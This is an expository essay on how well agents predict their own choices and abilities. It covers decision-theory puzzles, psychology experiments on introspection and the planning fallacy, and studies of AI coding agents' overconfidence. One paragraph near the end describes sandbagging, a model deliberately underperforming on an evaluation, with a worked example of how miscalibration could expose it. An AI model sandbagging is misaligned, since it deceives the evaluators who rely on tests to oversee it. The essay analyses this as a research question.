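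Hájek also questions the other steps. The diner need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may not yet have worked out which choice is rational, and working that out is the reason for deliberating. She can also be certain that she won't order white and still be able to order it.

Hájek's positive argument is that people have plenty of evidence about what they will choose. Someone weighing job offers from two universities might be unsure which she will take. If one university raises its salary offer by $10,000, it is natural for her to think she is now more likely to go there, even though she hasn't decided. Hájek also describes someone who has used her extensive knowledge of an unnamed agent's options and habits to estimate what that agent will choose. She then discovers, like Perry in the supermarket, that the agent is herself. It would be odd if this discovery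 left her without an estimate.

Levi says that such probabilities are useless for deliberation if they don't help determine the expected values of the options, though he doesn't claim that they are impossible or contradictory. He credits Wolfgang Spohn with a similar point. The diner chooses the wine she likes better, however likely she was to choose it. Hájek answers that probabilities also record uncertainty, and that some decision theories do use probabilities of this kind. In Brian Skyrms's account, for example, an agent starts with a probability for each option and uses these probabilities to calculate expected values. She then raises the probability of the options that do better than her current mixture of options, and repeats this until the probabilities settle.

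Levi and Hájek both hold that the strong thesis conflicts with standard versions of decision theory and with parts of game theory. They disagree mainly about whether this conflict counts against the thesis, as Hájek thinks, or against the theories, as Levi thinks.

Hájek seems right that people can have such probabilities, but it is harder to see how they could be a reason for choosing. Katia Vavova, in a published comment on Hájek, describes the disputed thesis as the view that it isn't rational to take predictions about one's own choice into account while deliberating. This thesis is about using predictions rather than having them. For example, a man may know that he will probably order dessert, but that is a poor reason to order it.

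The sophisticate can still predict in week 1 what she will do in week 3, because she isn't making that choice yet. The professor's case is less clear. If she is deciding only whether to agree to the review, she can predict whether she will do it. If she is also deciding now whether to do it, then on Levi's view she shouldn't predict that choice, and her question becomes close to the possibilist's.

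*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that nobody can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the choice isn't random. One obstacle is that the prediction can become part of the agent's situation. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant imagine an agent that decides to do the opposite of whatever a predictor says it will do, so the predictor can be right only if it withholds its prediction from the agent.

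### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant study agents that are part of the world they reason about, as all real agents are. They show that such an agent, caring only about money, can go wrong even when choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

One difficulty arises if the agent uses probabilities and already knows that it will take the $5. To evaluate the alternative, it has to calculate the probability of each outcome B given the action A of taking the $10:

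P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0 / 0.

The result is undefined. Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by this ratio. The agent could then have a value here, but that value could still be unreasonable.

A stranger difficulty arises for an agent that relies on logical proof. This agent knows its own program and the program of its simple universe, which pays out whatever bill the agent takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of this form:

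If I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y.

If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, even though the rule seems sensible and one would expect the agent to find no such proof.

The reason is what "if" means in this kind of logic. A conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so any conditional with a false first part is true. For example, "If Paris is in Japan, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true because Paris is not in Japan. Logicians call such statements vacuously true.

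Let P be the statement "If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0." The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. A long enough search will find it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the 5.
2. In that case P is true. The agent takes the 5 and gets 5, so the first half holds. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is vacuously true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent knows its own program, so it can prove this too.
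4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if you can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", you can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", □(□P → P) → □P.
5. P is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The agent takes the 5, so its statement "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true in the logical sense. Its mistake is to use this conditional as a guide to what would happen if it took the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof "spurious", but it is valid, so more thinking doesn't help the agent. The agent somewhat resembles the sophisticate with her coupon, since both rely on a prediction that their own behaviour helps to make true. Unlike the agent, though, the sophisticate is right about what would happen if she waited.

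### Proposed repairs

One repair is to have the agent look for short proofs first and act on the first one that shows what each action leads to. In this simple universe it then takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10. But spurious proofs can be short too. If someone rewrites the universe's program in a more complicated but equivalent form, the proof of the actual payoffs gets longer while the spurious proof hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

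Another is to make the agent slightly unsure what it will do, for example because its hardware might fail. Every action then has a nonzero probability, so the agent no longer has to divide by zero. But its estimates may still be bad. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always takes the left-hand path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it imagines doing so with damaged circuits. If this belief is the only reason it goes left, it learns nothing about the path on the right.

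A more promising repair is to make the agent try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. For example, a rule could make the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. Over many similar choices, the agent sometimes takes the $10 and learns that doing so gets it $10. The rule works by deliberately limiting what the agent knows about itself. Because the agent can never rule out any of its options, it also satisfies Levi's weak thesis.

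This repair fails when doing something unpredictably has different results from doing it habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. A single random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might not think a one-off lapse worth punishing. The agent could then learn that stealing is profitable. But if it made stealing its policy, the interviewer would see that and wouldn't hire it.

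Wei Dai's updateless decision theory does well on many problems in which others can predict the agent. The agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed it to do, which for the guard would presumably be not to steal. But the earlier self would have to foresee every situation the agent might face, and a realistic agent has to be able to think of possibilities that had not occurred to it before.

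People have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows she will take it may find it hard to imagine taking the $5, but she still sees that she would end up with less money. There is still no satisfactory formal account of how people and other intelligent agents compare an action they will take with one they won't. Demski and Garrabrant say they study the problem for this reason, not because they expect intelligent machines to choose badly when they know their own actions.

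## How well do people know themselves?

People are often wrong about why they did something, how they will behave and how good they are at a task. They tend to be more reliable about what they are feeling and whether they can remember something. Psychologists test this by comparing what people say about themselves with a separate record, such as the date a student handed in her thesis. When people forecast their own behaviour, most are closer to what O'Donoghue and Rabin call naifs, who wrongly expect to behave well, than to sophisticates, who foresee their own lapses.

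### Explaining a choice

The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own reasons is a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried look.

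Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On their account, people explain a choice by looking for a plausible cause and reporting it. They will be right if the real cause is obvious and plausible. A shopper whose choice of stocking was influenced by its position doesn't think of that cause, because position doesn't seem like a reason to prefer a stocking.

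Another of their studies tests this account more directly. They had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib for some students made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the effect. Students who saw the description only afterwards gave almost the same answer when asked to predict its effect. If the first group had been consulting their own reactions, they should have been more accurate than people who were guessing.

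In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to the standard Nisbett and Wilson had set, because each participant saw only one version of the situation. The effect of position shows up only when researchers compare many shoppers, so no single shopper could have observed it. Smith and Miller also complained that the theory was hard to refute, because Nisbett and Wilson attributed even correct reports to lucky guesses.

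One of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments shows why it is hard to judge individuals from group results. Students who had memorized the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the words doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Students gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, and for them such a reason may have been correct.

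Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in daily life. They add that they were no better than their participants at predicting which influences would matter.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection should be able to detect. A shopper may be right that the last pair felt softer to her without knowing that it felt softer because it came last. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon drew a related distinction, arguing that people can report accurately what they are attending to while they solve a problem, but are less reliable when they explain themselves afterwards. These objections leave much of Nisbett and Wilson's case intact, but limit it to the causes of a judgement. People may still know a good deal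 about what they were thinking.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a card-trick experiment that does not rely on group averages. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenters used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

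Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. They did no better when the two faces looked quite different. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so.

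Participants who were handed a photograph they hadn't chosen explained the choice with as much detail, emotion and confidence as when they were handed the one they had chosen. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the wrong photograph, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. These explanations cannot have come from a memory of the choice. But some trace of the original reason can survive, since a few people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a woman's smile while holding a photograph of someone solemn.

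People can also fail to notice swaps when they choose by taste or smell. In a later experiment by Hall et al. (2010), shoppers sampled pairs of jams or teas and said which they preferred. The experimenters then secretly gave them the other one to sample while they explained their choice. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

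These experiments show that a sincere, fluent and detailed explanation can be false without the speaker noticing. They don't show that people usually invent their reasons, because choosing between two strangers' faces matters little, and someone who trusts the experimenter has no reason to check the photograph.

### The interpreter

In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux found a similar effect in a patient whose surgeon had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. Each half of the brain receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people the left half controls speech.

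The researchers showed the patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which would be useful in the snow. The hemisphere that could speak had not seen the snow, but the patient immediately explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

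Gazzaniga calls the system that produces such explanations the "interpreter" and believes that everyone has one. This generalization is less certain than the observation itself, because few people have had the operation and their brains were already unusual before it. But the observation is especially clear, because the researchers knew both what had caused the choice and why the speaking hemisphere had no access to that information.

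The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses evidence of this kind to argue more broadly that people learn about their own beliefs, decisions and intentions with the same ability they use to understand others. A woman who sees a man checking his watch may infer that he wants to leave. According to Carruthers, she makes a similar inference to learn that she herself wants to leave, but with extra evidence, such as her inner speech, mental images and feelings. The inference is so quick that it seems to her like direct knowledge. Carruthers makes an exception for sensations and perceptions, which he thinks people can know without interpreting themselves.

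The theory predicts that people will make sincere mistakes about their own minds when the evidence is misleading, as the split-brain patient did. A less radical view, on which people have some direct access to their thoughts and fall back on interpretation when it fails, predicts the same mistakes. To decide between the two, researchers would need cases in which people know what they think even though the evidence Carruthers says they rely on is missing or points the other way. Such cases are hard to find because that evidence includes inner speech.

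### Predicting one's own good behaviour

Most people say they are more generous than their peers, so either they overrate themselves or they underrate everyone else. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning tested which in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000). They asked students to predict their own behavior and other people's, then observed how people behaved. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) summarizes these experiments and later ones.

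| Behaviour | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

The students' predictions about others were a little too high, but their predictions about themselves were much less accurate. They had a fairly accurate idea of how people behave but did not apply it to themselves.

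These averages don't show whether people can tell how they differ from others. In one of the voting studies, students' predictions of whether they would vote had a correlation of 0.51 with whether they did (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But strangers who knew only five facts about a student's attitude to the election did almost as well, at 0.48. Dunning also cites research in which roommates and parents were better than students at predicting how long the students' relationships would last.

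Dunning's explanation is that people see others as subject to circumstances and themselves as following their intentions. He and Emily Balcetis asked students whether they would help pick up a spilled box of jigsaw pieces if they were alone, and if they were in a group of three. The students thought they would be about 90% likely to help either way, but expected the share of other people who helped to fall from 72% alone to 50% in a group. In the real experiment, the share who helped fell from 50% to 23%. The students had overestimated how helpful others would be, but they were nearly right about how much being in a group would reduce helping, an effect they did not expect in themselves.

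People may not always understand others this well. Nisbett and Wilson report that when Bibb Latané and John Darley described their own experiments on helping, people said that the presence of others would make no difference to anyone. Culture may also affect how well people predict their own behaviour. At a summer school in Mallorca, children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave away many fewer sweets than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave away about as many as predicted.

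### Predicting when one will finish

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the belief that one's own project will go to plan even though most similar projects have run late. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students close to finishing their theses when they would submit them. On average, those who finished during the study had predicted 34 days and took 56. Only 30% of the students met their best estimate. Fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could".

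Still, students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. In the terms used for confidence, their forecasts had good discrimination but poor calibration. A supervisor who knew that her students usually took about 60% longer than they predicted could have corrected their estimates and used them.

Buehler and colleagues then asked other students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of the students' thoughts were plans for doing the work, while 7% concerned past experience and only 3% concerned problems that might arise. The students rarely mentioned their deadlines, although their predictions followed the deadlines closely. As Buehler and colleagues acknowledge, this suggests that thinking aloud also gives an incomplete account of how people reach a judgement.

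### Judging one's own ability

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning argued that people with little skill in an area make mistakes and also lack the knowledge they would need to notice them. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar can't use it to check her sentences. In their experiments on logic, grammar and humour, people in the bottom quarter placed themselves on average at the 62nd percentile, when they had actually scored at the 12th, meaning that they did better than only 12% of participants.

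Critics have pointed out that a similar pattern would appear even if everyone were equally bad at judging their own ability. Suppose that people on average think they are at the 65th percentile, and that their estimates are only loosely related to their scores:

average estimate = 65 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50).

Suppose the same formula relates everyone's self-estimate to their test score, and estimates rise much more slowly than scores. People at the 12th percentile might then place themselves at about the 54th, which is 42 points too high, while people at the 88th place themselves at about the 76th, only 12 points too low. The weak scorers look much less self-aware, but the formula is the same for everyone and the random errors around it could be too. The shallow slope is an example of regression to the mean, in which people with extreme scores usually give less extreme estimates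 because the estimates are noisy and test scores depend partly on luck.

In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their scores on an intelligence test. Using methods that allow for this artefact, they found little sign that low scorers were worse at judging themselves. But regression to the mean doesn't easily explain another of Kruger and Dunning's results. Among participants given a short training session in logic, the weakest became better at judging which of their earlier answers were right. It seems likely that lack of skill makes some mistakes harder to notice, but that the famous pattern greatly exaggerates the effect.

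Moore and Small (2007) found that people think they are above average at easy tasks and below average at hard ones. They attribute this to people knowing more about themselves than about others. Someone who finds a quiz hard knows that she did badly, but may not realize that everyone else did too. Moore and Healy (2008) therefore distinguish overestimating one's performance from overestimating one's rank. Both differ from excessive certainty, which is possible even in people who underrate themselves. For example, if people are 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, but 20% of them scored above 5, they are too certain, even though those who were wrong underestimated their scores.

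### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge their performance at work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools.

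Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

A programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, so to judge whether AI saved her time, she has to imagine how long the task would have taken the other way. Her beliefs about AI could easily influence this judgement, much as readers' beliefs about novels seem to have influenced their judgements of the Updike extract.

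The trial has held up better as evidence about self-knowledge than as evidence about AI tools. In an update, METR (2026) gave the original slowdown a confidence interval of 2% to 39% and reported a second experiment that began in August 2025. In that experiment, ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals for both new estimates included zero, so the results are compatible with no effect.

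METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the experiment missed the people and tasks that stood to gain the most. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks they expected to take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Such estimates may be right, but judgements of this kind were unreliable in the first trial. METR warns that programmers' own reports of large gains can't be trusted without a measurement.

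### What people know better than others do

Whether people know themselves better than others do depends on the trait. Simine Vazire tested this in 2010 by having 165 people rate their own personalities. Four friends and up to four strangers also rated each of them, and Vazire compared all the ratings with the participants' behaviour in a series of tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety-related traits, while friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. All three groups judged extraversion about equally well.

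Vazire had predicted this pattern from how easily others can see a trait and how closely it is tied to self-esteem. Anxiety is hard for others to see, so the person who feels it has an advantage in judging it. People want to be intelligent, which makes it harder for them to judge their own intellect fairly. Extraversion is easy to see and less closely tied to self-esteem. Dunning likewise accepts that people know their own private doubts and worries better than others do. But because they can't see the same feelings in others, they often conclude that they are unusually shy or indecisive.

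People can also tell fairly well whether a judgement they have just made was right. In a typical experiment, participants decide which of two faint patterns is stronger and then rate their confidence, which is usually higher after correct answers than after mistakes. In 2010 Stephen Fleming and colleagues adjusted the difficulty for each person so that all 32 participants got about 71% right. The participants still differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so being good at a task and knowing when one has succeeded at it are partly separate abilities.

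Fleming and Hakwan Lau explained in 2014 why comparing people without adjusting for how well they do the task can mislead. When someone finds a task easy, the evidence behind her correct answers is usually strong, so she can more easily tell them from her mistakes. Measures such as AUROC then rise even if she is no better at judging herself.

The remedy they describe starts from a standard measure of how well a person detects a signal. If H is how often she reports a signal when there is one, and F is how often she reports one when there isn't, then

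d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, H = 84% and F = 16% give a d′ of about 2. Researchers then work out what d′ a person with ideal self-knowledge would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. This is called meta-d′. If it is 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7, and her confidence has lost some of the information that was in her answers. A ratio of 1 means that her confidence is as good as those answers allow.

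### Monkeys that declined a test

An animal's behaviour can show whether it uses information about its own memory. In 2001 Robert Hampton reported an experiment in which two rhesus monkeys saw a picture on a screen and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. They got a peanut if they were right and nothing if they were wrong.

On some trials the monkeys could decline the test before they saw the pictures and get a guaranteed food pellet, which they liked less than a peanut. On other trials they had to take the test. Both monkeys did better on the tests they chose to take than on the ones they had to take, as expected if they knew when they had forgotten and declined those tests.

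The compulsory tests are essential to the design because they provide a baseline. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture half the time and otherwise guesses among four options. It will get 62.5% of the compulsory tests right, which is the half it remembers plus a quarter of the rest. On the tests it chooses to take, it will score the same if it declines at random, but it will get them all right if it declines whenever it has forgotten.

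To check whether the monkeys had learned to decline the test for some other reason, such as having waited a long time, Hampton left out the picture on a few trials, so that there was nothing to remember. The monkeys were more likely to decline on those trials. They also had to decide before the test appeared, so they couldn't have been reacting to how hard the choices looked. They must have been using something related to the state of their memory, though this doesn't show that they were conscious of it or thought of it as memory.

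The design separates using self-knowledge from talking about it. People asked to explain themselves can give a plausible theory instead, and a fluent answer may hide that they have no relevant information. The monkeys could not do this, and they gained only if their choices depended on whether they remembered, so the experiment measured control as well as monitoring. Researchers have since adapted the idea for language models.

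### Why people get themselves wrong

In some of these cases, more careful introspection would not have helped, because the person lacked the necessary information. The split-brain patient's speaking hemisphere had not received the picture of the snow, and the shopper could not see what she would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order.

People tend to fill gaps in their self-knowledge with a theory, usually without noticing, such as a theory about what makes novels moving or whether AI saves time. When they forecast their own behaviour, they seem to rely on their intentions, which would explain why they expect to help with the jigsaw however many people are in the room. A theory can also be right, so an accurate self-report based on one is not evidence of introspection.

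People also have a motive to think well of themselves. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, found that participants tended to define success in ways that flattered them only when they were under pressure to maintain their self-esteem. But this motive can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't predict that people will think they are below average at hard tasks. Buehler and colleagues also found that students were equally optimistic when they knew that the researchers would check their forecasts, so the planning fallacy isn't just an attempt to make a good impression.

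Motive may better explain why people don't learn from their mistakes. In a study by Buehler and colleagues, students blamed more temporary and specific causes for their own late projects than for a friend's. Someone who thinks she was late only because her laptop broke has no reason to allow extra time now that it works.

### Taking the outside view

The usual remedy is what Kahneman called the "outside view", in which the planner looks at how long similar projects have taken instead of imagining how this one will go. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the formal version, in which she collects comparable projects, works out how their durations or costs were distributed, and compares her own project with them.

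Remembering the past isn't enough for people to predict their own behaviour accurately. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish without any reminder of their past work. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. A third group recalled this too, then worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that might happen.

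| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Applied it to this assignment | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Only the group that applied the past to the present lost its optimism, but its forecasts were no more accurate than the other groups'. As many students in it overestimated the time they needed as underestimated it, so their errors cancelled out on average. Applying the past this way can keep someone from missing most of her own deadlines, but it doesn't help her predict the exact day she will finish.

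Asking another person had a similar drawback. Observers who read about a student from the first group predicted that the work would take 8.5 days on average, which was too pessimistic. The students' past records would also have been a poor comparison, because they said they usually finished about a day before a deadline but finished this short assignment several days early.

Knowing how someone else felt about an experience can help people predict their own feelings about it. Gilbert et al. (2009) asked students to predict how they would feel about a five-minute speed date (25 students) or an evaluation by their peers (88 students). Their predictions were more accurate when they knew only how another student had felt than when they had information about the experience itself. The samples were small, and a speed date is much simpler to forecast than a thesis. But most people would not have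 chosen the better method, since both the participants and independent judges expected information about the event to be more useful.

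## Do AI agents know what they can do and how long it will take?

AI agents can partly predict which tasks they can do, but in most studies they greatly overestimate how often they will succeed. They are also poor at predicting how long a task will take them. Unlike people, recent agents usually overestimate the time.

Early research looked at questions that a language model can answer in one go. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) measured P(IK), or "probability that I know", which is a model's estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. It found that models could predict fairly well which questions they would get right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) extended the idea to agents as P(IS), or "probability that I succeed".

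Success at a long task is harder to predict than whether a model knows a fact, such as the capital of France. To fix a bug, an agent has to read files, edit code and run tests, and one bad step can spoil the result. If it needs twenty steps and gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get them all right only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. An agent that judged its chances by how easy each step looked would be badly overconfident.

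### Contracts with a penalty for failure

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, which used 1,140 programming tasks, every model was overconfident even though the prompt warned that failure could have serious consequences. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning because a model might otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it could.

Newer and larger models were not generally better at this. Anthropic's Claude models became less overconfident as their general ability rose, and seemed to get better at telling which tasks they could do. But most of them were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models, which showed no trend. People may be no better. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Trent Cash and colleagues in which models answered trivia questions and interpreted drawings, and their confidence separated right answers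 from wrong ones about as well as people's did, or better.

The second experiment used the contracts that pay $1 for success and take away $1 for failure. Each model received nine contracts, one at a time, and could see its earlier decisions, code and results. If its chance of success is p, accepting a contract is worth on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1 dollars,

which is positive only if p is above 50%. Because each model could do half the tasks, accepting every contract earned nothing on average, and so did declining every contract. A model with perfect self-knowledge would accept only the half it could do and earn 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.50 per contract, or $4.50 over all nine.

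Experience helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model was still overconfident on the ninth contract, with an average estimate above 50%.

The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, not by getting better at telling doable tasks from impossible ones. If a model accepts a share h of the doable contracts and a share f of the impossible ones, its average profit per contract is (h − f)/2 dollars. A model that accepts 95% of the doable contracts and 85% of the impossible ones earns 5 cents per contract. By accepting only 70% and 30%, it can earn 20 cents without ranking the tasks any differently.

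### Were the choices rational?

The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates. Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, then found the confidence level in each group that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. Nearly all the decisions fitted these cut-offs. The models therefore did badly mainly because their estimates were too high, not because they ignored those estimates.

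The cut-offs also indicate how a model treats risk. At the cut-off p, a rational agent with wealth w should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u is its utility, meaning how much it values a given amount of money, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

For example, suppose a model has earned nothing yet and accepts only when its confidence is above 70%. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −0.7/0.3 ≈ −2.3, so the model weighs losing a dollar more than twice as heavily as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. This probably helped them, because an agent that overestimates its chances should require more than 50% confidence before accepting.

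The evidence that the models were rational is limited. The equation produces a utility that rises with wealth for any cut-offs between 0 and 100%, so this part of the analysis could not have shown that a model was irrational. The stronger evidence is that the models kept to their cut-offs. But each model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so it could have based the decision on the number it had just written. The prompt also told models to decline contracts they weren't confident about, which may explain some of their caution.

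It is also unclear whether the models knew anything about themselves in particular. The doable tasks came from 271 tasks that every model had solved, and the impossible ones from 193 that every model had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. A model could therefore have earned the full $0.50 per contract just by recognizing which tasks are hard for language models in general.

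Overconfidence may sometimes make an AI system safer. Researchers worry about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. A model that expects to score 80% but wants to score 40% would deliberately answer half the questions wrongly. If it can actually get only 50% of them right, it will score 25%. Barkan and colleagues suggest that the models they tested would miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

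### Forecasts during and after the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents' estimates improve as they work. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of test tasks in which agents fix problems in real software. Agents could use tools up to 70 times per task and gave a new estimate after each use.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they grew familiar with a task, although the researchers had expected agents' estimates to improve. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so at first their estimates became more informative. But it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and in the later steps their estimates distinguished solved from failed tasks less well than at the start. Models with extended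 reasoning did no better than the others.

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines of code across about four files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running the same model estimated the chance that the solution was correct. The second agent had not done the work, so the experiment tested how well a model can judge what agents built on it can do. The researchers also collected estimates before each attempt, when the judging agent could read the code but not run or change it.

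| Model | Actual success | Predicted success, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | AUROC, after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were very overconfident after the work, and their confidence was only weakly related to whether their solutions were correct. They distinguished successes from failures slightly better beforehand, even though they had less information, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for the discrimination score is 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

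If the difference is real, one explanation is that a plausible solution raises the judging agent's confidence even when the solution is wrong. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the judging agent gave a 45% chance of success, because the setting's exact name would be hard to find without looking it up. After seeing sensible-looking code that turned out to fail, it gave 82%.

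Estimates made partway through an attempt were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell by about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed, so a user could not have relied on the drop to decide when to stop the agent. The Sonnet models in the other study became more confident as they worked. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

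Kaddour and colleagues also asked the judging agent to look for bugs before it gave an estimate, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. In one case, an agent had added a missing field to a library catalogue's search settings, but the change failed. The ordinary judge had given it an 85% chance of being correct. The judge that was looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%.

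But a model can lower its estimates without getting better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by about 11 points when the solution was correct and 12 points when it was wrong. Anyone who knew the model's record could have made nearly the same correction by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the drop was 8 points for correct solutions and 16 for wrong ones, and for Gemini 3 Pro it was 5 and 18. These two models may have found some of the mistakes, but neither difference was statistically significant. The extra checking also raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

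### What if the test is wrong?

An agent can look overconfident when a test marks its correct work as wrong. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the flawed tasks can be too strict, too vague or misleading.

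The table gives a rough estimate of how much this could affect Kaddour and colleagues' results if 30 of their 100 tasks were broken and the agents failed all 30. It shows the success rate on the 70 sound tasks, and the rate over all 100 if every solution to a broken task had really been correct.

| Model | Predicted success | Recorded success | Success on sound tasks | Success if all 30 were correct |
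|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 39% | 57% |

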